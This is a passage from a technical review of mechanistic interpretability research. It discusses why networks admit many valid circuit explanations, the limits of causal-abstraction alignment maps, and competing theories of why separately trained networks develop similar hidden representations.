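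Many of these explanations are closely related, however. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 gate assignments for one circuit. Four of them differ only in how they describe the last neuron: as "Q", "not P", "Q and not P" or "P implies Q", where P and Q are the two neurons before it. Under this labelling, exactly one of P and Q is 1 on every input, so the four gates give the same result. Setting P and Q both to 1, and then both to 0, could distinguish all four, but the first strategy doesn't include interventions.

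Some of the duplication under the second strategy is also superficial. In the same network, four of the 56 possible XOR formulas passed. Two of these use the same neurons and differ only in whether a neuron's high value means "A and B" or "not both". But the formulas also differ in which of two neurons stands for "A or B". The totals therefore overstate the number of truly different explanations, but removing the superficial duplicates would still leave more than one.

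Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Training to a lower loss made little difference. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Combining any of these with all of the earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network.

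### Causal abstraction and flexible maps

The interchange test comes from causal abstraction, a theory that *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and matching interventions on the two always have matching effects. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this agreement doesn't determine where in the network each variable is. A constructive abstraction does, because it assigns every variable its own group of neurons, with no overlaps. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers usually first apply an invertible map, called an alignment map, to the layer and then assign variables to the new coordinates. The standard method, distributed alignment search, trains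 a rotation to make the interchange interventions succeed.

The answer depends crucially on which alignment maps are allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that each layer gives different inputs different hidden vectors and that, for each possible output, every layer has some hidden vector that leads to it. The network must also have enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

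This is because such a map can work like a lookup table. If the hidden vector identifies the input, the map can calculate any intermediate value in the algorithm and store it in one coordinate. After we change that coordinate, the inverse map can return a hidden vector that makes the network give the required output. The test then succeeds because the map does the calculations, whether or not the network also does them.

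Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice. They used Pythia models with random weights, which can't identify indirect objects, and tested an algorithm that first records whether a sentence mentions the two names in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible enough nonlinear map, the IIA was close to 100%. During training, Pythia-410M began to do the task only at about step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly perfectly at every step. The scores for rotations followed the model's accuracy much more closely.

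These maps worked on new sentences, but the IIA was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. Testing on unseen names is therefore a useful check, although a map could still pass it, because the theorem guarantees a map for all possible inputs.

The theorem by Sutter and colleagues resembles an older argument in philosophy that almost any object implements almost any computation if we are free to choose how physical states correspond to computational ones. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that philosophers had expected causal requirements to block this argument. The theorem is a version of the argument that holds even when those requirements are met.

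### Different circuits in the same language model

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can run different searches on the same model and compare the results. Li and Subramani (2026) did this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* for six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate how much each part of the model contributes to an answer. For each example, they kept the 10% of parts with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the parts they kept for at least half of the examples.

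| | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Individual MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the two methods' circuits | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit (EAP-IG) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same share (RelP) | 78.4% | 4.5% |

Overlap is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.23 share about 37% of their parts. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task.

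The second and third rows show that the circuits of heads and blocks were consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task. With EAP-IG, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit, and with RelP the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. So two models that appear to share a circuit of heads and blocks may share only parts that are important for every task, and differences between their neuron circuits may come from the examples used.

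In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits that do the same job. Their circuits, called sheaves, can still do the task when every connection outside them carries zero. After finding one sheaf for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sheaves had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the model's total, and both were 100% accurate. They shared only 96 connections, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The researchers went on to find 20 sheaves, and the number of connections common to all of them kept shrinking.

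They conclude that the model normally contains many mechanisms for this task, but their evidence doesn't fully establish that. When they deleted the first sheaf and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give, even though the remaining network contained 93% of the second sheaf's connections. The second sheaf evidently doesn't take over when the first is missing, as a spare mechanism would. The search also trains thousands of on-off switches until the pruned network does the task, so it may create a mechanism that the full model doesn't use.

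### When do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Two 2026 studies tried to answer this by testing whether a circuit found on one set of inputs also works on another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a copying task in which the model had to predict "D" from a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". The researchers grouped tokens into four bands by frequency in the training data, added a mixed control group, and extracted three circuits per group from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

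Circuits from different bands contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only in one band's circuit also improved performance on the others, which suggests that they were not specialised. In every model larger than 70M parameters, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also showed that the activations were interchangeable. Even repeated searches on the same band gave different circuits.

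The search method, ACDC, helps explain this. It goes through the connections and removes those with little effect on the output. When either of two connections would be enough, small details may determine which one it keeps. A similar search on the combined XOR network could end with either pair of hidden units, depending on which unit it tried to remove first.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. In the six models where the rules relied on different components, the circuits differed in both structure and function. The negative result for token frequency has limits, though, because the researchers didn't look for specialisation within a component or at particular token positions.

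The second study, *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), changed the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks. It compared 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did.

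The 7 pairs are the best evidence that a model handles variants of one task differently. The 86 pairs are harder to interpret, because the circuit for an easy variant may be part of the circuit for a harder one. Comparing the circuits' connections would not have settled this, because the median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that succeeded in both. Some of the model's circuits therefore differed substantially even when they were interchangeable.

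Conversely, one circuit can combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition but scored −0.17 on the box questions, which is worse than having no circuit. The circuit for box questions recovered 60% on its own task and 12% on addition. A single circuit found on the mixture recovered 92% on addition and 70% on the box questions, and almost all of its connections came from the two separate circuits. So even if two networks each have one accurate circuit for a task, each network may use more than one mechanism.

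### Would stricter criteria leave only one explanation?

One response is to accept only the smallest valid circuit. This removes unnecessary parts, but several circuits can tie for smallest, as in the combined XOR network. Chen and colleagues found a sheaf for indirect objects with only three connections, but they could still find other good sheaves after ruling out any one of the three. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra neuron is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. The smallest circuit may also leave out part of what the network does. In the combined XOR network, both pairs of units contribute to the output, but each minimal circuit includes only one pair.

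A second response is to make the intervention tests stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's states, and that researchers should have to show that anything left out has no effect. This would settle the XOR case. Deleting either pair of units halves the totals, even though the final answers stay correct, so the explanation would have to include both pairs.

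Changing several variables at once also helps. For example, it can distinguish the four gates that differ only on combinations of values that never normally occur. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends such interventions, along with non-overlapping groups of variables and checks for omitted causes. It warns that even together, these measures don't rule out every contrived map. They also don't determine the level of detail.

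A third option is to restrict the alignment maps, usually to linear ones. This blocks the lookup tables, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also give misleading results. For example, suppose a layer holds two numbers for an addition problem. The first, $c$, is 1 if the ones digits carry and 0 otherwise. The second, $t$, is the final tens digit. Later layers use only $t$.

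For 27 + 64 = 91, the layer holds (1, 9). For 18 + 11 = 29, it holds (0, 2). Replacing $c$ in the first problem with its value from the second has no effect on the answer. But suppose that we first apply the invertible linear map

$$(c, t) \to (c,\ t - c),$$

which turns (1, 9) into (1, 8). We now replace the first coordinate with 0 and map (0, 8) back to $c = 0$, $t = 8$. The network answers 81, just as if it had used $c$ to work out the tens digit. The interchange test succeeds, although the network never uses $c$ after this layer.

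Something similar seems to happen in Llama-3.1-8B. Rotations alone had failed to find a carry variable in this model, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues found one by also allowing a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates. Within that plane, one direction separated problems with and without a carry, and moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. Removing the whole plane only lowered the model's addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model may have compensated, but in another test the researchers could also use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10. This suggests that the link between the two directions came from the alignment map.

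They also prove that rotations can produce such spurious variables, under stricter conditions. If we allowed only individual neurons, we would miss variables that a network spreads over many neurons. Restricting the maps therefore requires an assumption about how networks store information, and the interchange test can't confirm that assumption by itself.

The last response is to accept that a network has a set of equivalent explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues favour this view of their circuits, and suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most of the repeated searches. If we only want to predict or control a model, it may not matter which explanation we use. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) applies a related idea to comparing networks. A circuit can be mapped to a simpler description in more than one way, so the paper compares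 the networks' simpler descriptions.

This still requires a rule for which explanations count as equivalent. If equal answers were enough, the two XOR circuits would be equivalent, and so would any two networks with the same behaviour. A stricter rule could also require them to respond in the same way to interventions, but whether they do again depends on the level of detail and the maps we allow.

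Whatever the rule, comparing two networks should start with repeated circuit searches in each one. As with sparse-autoencoder features, a mismatch between the two networks is informative only if it is larger than the mismatch between searches of the same network. Better evidence of a difference would be that no explanation of the first network, at a stated level of detail, passes the intervention tests in the second.

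## What could explain the convergence of hidden layers?

Separately trained networks have more similar hidden layers than their outputs require, although researchers disagree about how similar they are. Proposed explanations attribute the similarity to the training algorithm, the data, the tasks, the width of the network or the symmetries of the function it learns.

### Noise in training

Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. Each step calculates the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) argues that this randomness and the finite step size can together make hidden layers match.

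Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derive the effect by comparing one step with a smooth path. A step with learning rate $\eta$ takes the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 - \eta\nabla\ell$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the batch. If the weights instead slide continuously down some loss $\phi$ for a time $\eta$, they end at approximately

$$\theta_0 - \eta\nabla\phi + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2\phi\,\nabla\phi.$$

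With $\phi = \ell$, the last term would make the path miss the end of the step. We can cancel that term by adding $\eta\phi_1$ to the loss, with $\nabla\phi_1 = \frac{1}{2}\nabla^2\ell\,\nabla\ell$. Since the gradient of $\|\nabla\ell\|^2$ is $2\nabla^2\ell\,\nabla\ell$, the solution is

$$\phi = \ell + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla\ell\|^2.$$

SGD therefore acts roughly as if the loss included a penalty on large gradients. Ziyin and colleagues call this penalty the entropic term, by analogy with physical forces that come from disorder rather than energy. When they cut an image classifier's learning rate to a tenth, its gradients grew, as we would expect if the higher learning rate had been keeping them small.

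The penalty matters because networks with the same outputs can have different gradients. Take a linear network with $h = W_1x$ and $\hat y = W_2h$, and suppose the labels are $y = Vx + \epsilon$, where the noise $\epsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $x$. At the best fit $W_2W_1 = V$, and the only remaining error on each example is the noise. With squared error, the average squared gradient for a single example is then

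$$4\left(\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2\,\mathbb{E}\|W_2^\top\epsilon\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\epsilon\|^2\,\mathbb{E}\|h\|^2\right).$$

Making the hidden activations larger and $W_2$ smaller lowers the first term and raises the second, so the minimum balances the two. Suppose the input and the noise each have two independent coordinates with variance 1, and $V$ is the identity. The hidden layer $(x_1, x_2)$ gives the minimum penalty of 32, while $(2x_1, x_2)$ gives 50. Rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the penalty.

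Now train a second network on the same data, but with the first input coordinate multiplied by 4. The hidden layers that minimise the entropic term and those that minimise weight decay, an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights, are as follows (up to a rotation):

| Penalty | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic term | $(x_1, x_2)$ | about $(1.71x_1, 1.71x_2)$ |
| Weight decay | $(x_1, x_2)$ | $(2x_1, x_2)$ |

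Under the entropic term, the two networks differ only in overall scale. Under weight decay, the second network keeps part of the distortion in its inputs, and no combination of rotation and rescaling can make the layers match.

### The theorem for deep linear networks

Ziyin and Chuang prove the general result for a deep linear network that sits between two fixed invertible matrices:

$$f(x) = M^O W_D\cdots W_1 M^I x$$

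The fixed matrices represent the rest of a larger network. Two of these networks can differ in depth, width, fixed matrices and initial weights, and each can receive the inputs through its own invertible matrix. If both are wide enough to fit the data and each reaches a best fit with the smallest possible entropic term, every hidden layer of one matches every hidden layer of the other, up to a rotation and one overall rescaling.

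Most best fits don't have this property, because we can insert any invertible matrix after one layer and its inverse before the next. The proof asks when such an insertion can no longer lower the entropic term. This requires the covariance of the hidden vectors to be proportional to the covariance of the loss gradients with respect to those vectors. Together with the requirement that the network fit the data, it gives

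$$h(x) = c\,R\,\sqrt{S}\,E^\top\Sigma_x^{-1/2}x.$$

Here $x$ is the original input, before either network's matrix changes it, and $\Sigma_x$ is its covariance. $S$ and $E$ contain the singular values and right singular vectors of $\Sigma_\epsilon^{1/2}V\Sigma_x^{1/2}$, where $\Sigma_\epsilon$ is the covariance of the label noise. Only the scale $c$ and the rotation $R$ can vary between networks or layers.

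Ziyin and Chuang explain that different layers can match because the first layer converts the input to the shared form and the middle layers only rotate it. A nonlinear network can't always work this way, since it may need several layers to compute its answer. In the convolutional classifiers that Kornblith and colleagues compared, a layer's best match in another copy was usually the layer at the same depth, so the layers were not interchangeable.

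The theorem also depends on noise in the labels. Without it, every example's gradient would be zero at a perfect fit, and the entropic term would be the same for every such fit. Ziyin and Chuang add that the alignment fails if the remaining error depends on the input. It does in language, where the next word is much easier to predict after "the United States of" than after "she bought a".

They list six other ways to break the alignment:

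- adding weight decay;
- training with infinitely small steps, which preserves differences between the networks' initial weights;
- giving the networks differently transformed labels;
- stopping at a saddle point or local minimum;
- giving each network some information that the other lacks;
- choosing a learning rate too high for training to settle at the aligned solution, which can have a very steep loss around it.

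In linear networks, weight decay breaks the match between different layers and between networks with differently transformed inputs. Networks of the same depth trained on the same inputs still match up to a rotation, because the solution with the smallest weights is unique up to a rotation. So if networks trained from two seeds match, the cause could be weight decay just as easily as gradient noise.

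### How well does the noise theory fit nonlinear networks?

Ziyin and colleagues trained pairs of six-layer networks on MNIST digits, with 128 neurons in each hidden layer. One network in each pair received images that had been multiplied by a random matrix. The researchers report that every pair of hidden layers became almost perfectly aligned, both in linear networks and in networks with tanh neurons. The hidden layers were much more similar to each other than to the input images.

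The result for tanh goes beyond the theorem, but it isn't clear that the entropic term caused it. The networks were trained with Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size and so changes the penalty. Labels for handwritten digits also have little noise, and the remaining errors depend on the image.

A second check compared ImageNet-trained vision transformers of different sizes. Attention and MLP layers had positive CKA scores within and between models, and later layers aligned better than the first ones. The comparison used only 300 images and no shuffled baseline. With so few images, chance correlations alone can give wide layers a high CKA, so positive scores are weak evidence.

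The effect may also be small in practice. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* notes that SGD's tendency to shrink gradients is apparently weaker than its tendency to avoid sharply curved regions of the loss. A theory that includes only the first tendency could therefore predict the wrong hidden layer.

### Structure in the data

Networks could also agree because their training data contain the same patterns. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work this out for word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word based on which words appear near each other. For words $i$ and $j$, the relevant statistic is approximately

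$$M_{ij} = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that they occur together and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. It is positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict. If the vectors have enough coordinates, the inner product of two words' vectors is approximately $M_{ij}$.

Suppose the statistic is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite seasons. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) for spring, summer, autumn and winter have these inner products. They lie on a circle, and any other set of vectors with the same inner products differs from this one only by a rotation or reflection. Two word-embedding models trained on the same text should therefore learn the same geometry, even if their coordinates differ.

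The circle appears because the statistic depends only on the time between two seasons. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and show that it holds approximately for months and historical years in Wikipedia. For months, it makes the main directions of the embeddings sine and cosine waves over the year. If the association between words falls off exponentially with the time between them, the wave that repeats $n$ times a year has an amplitude proportional to

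$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2\pi^2n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly the association falls, in units of half a year. With $\sigma = 1$, the once-a-year wave has about 3.7 times the variance of the twice-a-year wave. A plot of the two main directions therefore shows a circle, and adding further directions reveals ripples. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. For US states, the main directions vary slowly across the map.

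Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, in larger text-embedding models and inside language models. They also tested what happens without the most obvious evidence. In a Wikipedia matrix covering 25,000 words, they removed all the entries for pairs of months, then calculated embeddings of 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (The plot left out May, which is also a common verb.)

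Seasonal words explain this. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and many other words also carry information about the time of year. The seasonal pattern gets stronger with the number of such words, while removing the pairs of months changes only 144 entries. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

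Huh and colleagues made a related argument for contrastive models. In their idealised setting, the inner product of two inputs' embeddings equals the same log-ratio plus a constant. If images and text record the same events one for one, both kinds of data have the same co-occurrences, so models trained on each should learn the same geometry. Real captions omit much of what an image shows, so by this argument we should expect only partial agreement.

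The proofs cover word embeddings, not the layers of a transformer. A word embedding has one vector for "May", while a language model can use the context to separate the month from the verb. Karkada and colleagues found that the representations of the months became more circular in later layers when the prompt made the meaning clear. Their theory doesn't yet explain this, or which neurons or circuits use the circle.

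In some models, the statistics alone also don't determine the vectors. If a model has separate vectors for a word and for its neighbours, the two sets have the same linear freedom as final embeddings and unembeddings, so there are many solutions and the one the model reaches depends on the training method.

### Many tasks, capacity and simplicity

Huh and colleagues suggest three further causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so models trained on more tasks should have fewer options. Larger models can get closer to the best solution, so if the same solution is best for all of them, they should also get closer to each other. Deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly. There may also be fewer simple solutions than complicated ones.

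The XOR networks show how extra tasks can rule out some hidden layers. Suppose the network must also output 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Network A's two-unit layer still works, because its second unit already computes this output. Network B's layer fails, because it merges 00 with 11. If we add a third task, such as reporting the first input, Network A's layer fails too, because it merges 01 with 10.

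A layer that keeps all four inputs distinct contains enough information for any task. Adding tasks can't rule out such a layer by requiring more information, and the layer can still differ between networks by any invertible map that later layers can undo. Tasks would constrain the layer further if their answers had to be read from it linearly, but then it would be acting as a final embedding. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect that networks will keep similar information than that they will place inputs at similar distances from each other.

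Greater capacity also helps explain the convergence only if the best solution has a single representation. In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues analysed, a wider hidden layer could arrange the training examples in almost any way without changing the outputs. Larger networks could therefore agree more closely on their predictions while their hidden layers had more freedom to differ.

Training might remove some of the hidden layers' freedom. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* that weight decay makes very similar neurons merge into identical ones, which would limit the number of distinct neurons in a layer however wide it is. They prove a special case and report similar numbers of duplicates, relative to size, in the attention layers of vision transformers with about 80 million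 and 300 million parameters. But two models with the same number of distinct neurons could still have different ones.

The simplicity explanation depends on what we mean by simple. For linear networks, minimising the weights and minimising the activations can lead to different hidden layers. Ziyin and Chuang argue that simplicity can't explain their theorem, because all the solutions compute the same function and are therefore equally simple. The function is the same, but the entropic term favours small activations and small gradients. We could also call that a preference for simple internals, so the disagreement is partly about what "simple" means.

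### Averaging over many neurons

Very wide layers can agree even if they have learned nothing. If each neuron's incoming weights are random, every neuron responds to the inputs differently, but the average over many neurons is predictable. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* attributes this agreement to the law of large numbers.

In a layer of ReLU neurons whose incoming weights are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the similarity of two inputs can be measured by multiplying their activations in each neuron and averaging over the layer. For two perpendicular input vectors of length 1, the expected similarity is $1/(2\pi)$, or about 0.159, with a standard deviation between layers of about 0.047 for 100 neurons and 0.005 for 10,000. Wide layers therefore have almost the same similarity matrix, so one layer's activations are approximately a rotation of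 the other's, even though no neuron in one needs a counterpart in the other.

This explanation fits the findings that wider image classifiers resemble each other more and that few individual neurons match. It also provides a baseline for similarity scores, since two untrained networks of the same width can score highly on the same inputs. It doesn't predict agreement between different depths, because each further random layer changes the similarities again. It also can't explain agreement between images and captions unless the two sets of inputs already have similar geometry.

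Training changes the neurons, which makes the argument less certain. In very wide networks, features either stay as they were at the start or develop during training, depending on how the initial weights and learning rate change with width. The argument applies directly to fixed features. It can also apply to trained features, but only if the neurons in every run are effectively draws from the same distribution. Networks that add numbers using five of 29 possible frequencies don't meet this condition, because different seeds pick different frequencies.

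### Maximising the margin

Another explanation applies to classifiers that fit their training data perfectly. An example's margin is the logit of the right answer minus the highest wrong logit. Larger weights can increase the margin without limit, so one compares margins between networks whose weights have the same total size. In logistic regression with separable classes, gradient descent moves the direction of the weights towards the one with the largest possible margin. If training has a similar effect on neural networks, the task may determine their features.

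*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) applies this idea to algebraic tasks. It derives Fourier features for modular addition and irreducible representations for other groups, which are the same features researchers had already found in trained networks.

In addition modulo 7, combining frequencies still widens the margin if we keep the sum of the cosine amplitudes at 1 and divide it equally among them:

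| Frequencies used | Margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.17 |

With this measure of size, the network with the largest margin uses all the frequencies, so different seeds should use the same ones. McCracken and colleagues found that one-hidden-layer networks without trainable embeddings did learn every available frequency, but networks with trainable embeddings or more layers learned only a few. The networks that learned only a few may not have reached the largest margin, or their architecture may make a different combination optimal.

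A related effect appears in the last hidden layer of ordinary image classifiers. Papyan and colleagues found in 2020 that, late in training, the vectors for each class cluster tightly around their mean, and the class means form a regular simplex. For three classes this is an equilateral triangle, and for four a regular tetrahedron. Later work explained this arrangement as the one that minimizes the usual classification loss with a little weight decay.

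In a regular simplex, every class is equally far from every other. If dogs and ships trade positions between two training seeds, a rotation or reflection can swap them back. A simplex would therefore produce similar final embeddings even in a classifier with too few classes to satisfy the diversity condition. But ten classes need at least nine dimensions to form a simplex, so this symmetry can't prevent the rearrangements that Nielsen and colleagues found in two-dimensional embeddings. Earlier layers don't have to form a simplex, although classes tend to become better separated from one layer to the next.

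### Symmetries that pass through the layers

Two networks can compute different functions that share a symmetry. For example, two image classifiers might disagree about some photographs while each gives the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) shows what a shared symmetry implies for hidden layers.

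A function is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding way. Reversing a photograph should also reverse the map of objects that an image-segmentation network produces from it. If the output doesn't change at all, as with a class label, the function is invariant, which is a special case. A small invariant example is

$$f(x) = \tanh(2x_1 + x_2) + \tanh(x_1 + 2x_2).$$

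Swapping the inputs doesn't change the output, but it swaps the activations of the two hidden neurons. On the input (1, 0) the hidden layer is about (0.96, 0.76), and on (0, 1) it is about (0.76, 0.96).

The proof relies on the weights being identifiable. Suppose swapping a tanh network's two inputs never changes its output. If we swap the weights attached to those inputs instead, we get a second network that computes the same function. For a minimal tanh network, two sets of weights that give the same function can differ only in the order and signs of the neurons. Swapping the inputs must therefore have the same effect on the hidden layer as reordering its neurons and perhaps changing some signs.

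Shahverdi and colleagues extend this argument to deep networks and other groups of symmetries. If a network is equivariant and its weights are identifiable, each layer is equivariant too. The theorem allows for unused and duplicated neurons, as long as the weights are identifiable in a smaller network without them. This condition holds for tanh networks and some others, but whether it holds for deep ReLU networks and deep networks with softmax attention is an open question. The theorem also excludes skip connections, so it doesn't cover standard transformers.

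They checked the prediction by training networks on CIFAR-10 to reconstruct or classify images. In the second half of training, an extra loss encouraged the outputs to respect left-right mirroring but had no term for individual layers. In the tanh networks, most first-layer filters were symmetric, antisymmetric or paired with a mirrored copy, sometimes with the opposite sign.

To measure this, the researchers fitted a linear map that predicts a layer's response to a mirrored input from its response to the original. The table gives the median relative error on new random inputs:

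| Network | After first nonlinearity | After second linear layer |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh, reconstruction | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GELU, reconstruction | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Tanh, classification | 0.077 | 0.054 |
| GELU, classification | 0.19 | 0.064 |

Errors were higher in every case for up-down mirroring, which the training didn't encourage. GELU does worse after the first nonlinearity because $\mathrm{GELU}(z) - \mathrm{GELU}(-z) = z$. Two neurons can therefore pass a linear signal to the next layer without being symmetric themselves, and the symmetry appears only when that layer combines them. In a separate network with eight attention heads, two heads swapped their attention patterns when the image was mirrored.

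This explains why networks might share some structure, but not why their hidden layers would match. One network could contain many symmetric filters and another mostly mirrored pairs, and both would satisfy the theorem. The theorem also doesn't explain why training finds an equivariant function.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Agreement up to rotation | Agreement between different layers | Variation between seeds |
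|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient noise, in linear networks | Yes, with rescaling | Yes, all hidden layers | Only rotation and scale |
| Weight decay, in linear networks | Yes, for the same inputs and depth | Not in general | Only rotation |
| Structure in the data | Yes, in word embeddings | No prediction | Little, for strong patterns |
| Many tasks, capacity, simplicity | Not necessarily | No prediction | Less with more tasks or larger models |
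| Random features | Yes, in very wide layers | No | Individual neurons vary, similarities hardly do |
| Largest margin | Yes, for simplex-shaped final embeddings | No prediction | None in which frequencies appear |
| Layerwise equivariance | No, only a shared symmetry | Every layer has the symmetry, perhaps in different forms | The form can vary |

Several of these causes can operate together. For instance, the data could determine which patterns are worth representing, while training determines how much the layer stretches each one. A high similarity score between networks trained from two different seeds is compatible with most of these causes, so the best tests change one cause while keeping the others fixed.

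### Experiments that could separate them

To test whether gradient noise explains the convergence, we could take a trained linear network, stretch its hidden layer, and adjust the next layer's weights so that the network still computes the same function. We would then continue training several copies. With SGD and no weight decay, the stretch should gradually disappear. With full-batch gradient descent in tiny steps, it should remain, because the network already fits the data. Weight decay should also remove the stretch, so we would need a second network with transformed inputs to distinguish the effect of weight decay from that of noise.

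Ziyin and colleagues ran a less controlled version for *Neural Thermodynamics*. They trained pairs of small linear and ReLU networks to imitate a fixed network, transformed the inputs to one network in each pair, and varied the batch size, weight decay and optimiser. Strong weight decay eliminated the alignment, as the theory predicts. In one setting tracked during training, alignment rose as the entropic term fell, and alignment was less closely related to the loss.

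Batch size made little difference. This is consistent with the theory, because batch size changes the strength of the penalty at the best fit but not which solution minimises it. It is also consistent with noise playing no part. The networks were trained from scratch under each setting, so they could also have learned different functions, especially with strong weight decay.

Changing the labels would be a more distinctive test. In the two-coordinate example, multiplying the first input by 4 changes only the scale of the hidden layer, but multiplying the first label by 4, including its noise, should stretch the hidden layer's first direction fourfold relative to the second. Ziyin and Chuang said in 2025 that no experiment had yet confirmed this dependence on the labels.

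Karkada and colleagues tested the role of the data by removing the month pairs from a matrix of word statistics, but they didn't retrain a language model. A stronger experiment would be to train language models from several seeds on text edited so that neither the months nor other seasonal words follow the calendar. If the circle comes from these statistics, it should disappear in every seed, but remain in models trained on the original text with a different optimiser. Ziyin and Chuang cite a study by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues in which models trained on completely unrelated data showed no alignment, so an explanation based only on the training algorithm would be incomplete.

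We could test the effect of averaging by comparing trained and untrained networks at several widths. Only agreement beyond that of the untrained networks would need an explanation based on learning. We could test the effect of multiple tasks by adding tasks while keeping the inputs and architecture fixed, then measuring each layer's information content and geometry. Méloux and colleagues found fewer valid circuit explanations when they trained a small network on several logic gates, but they didn't measure whether hidden layers from different seeds became more alike.
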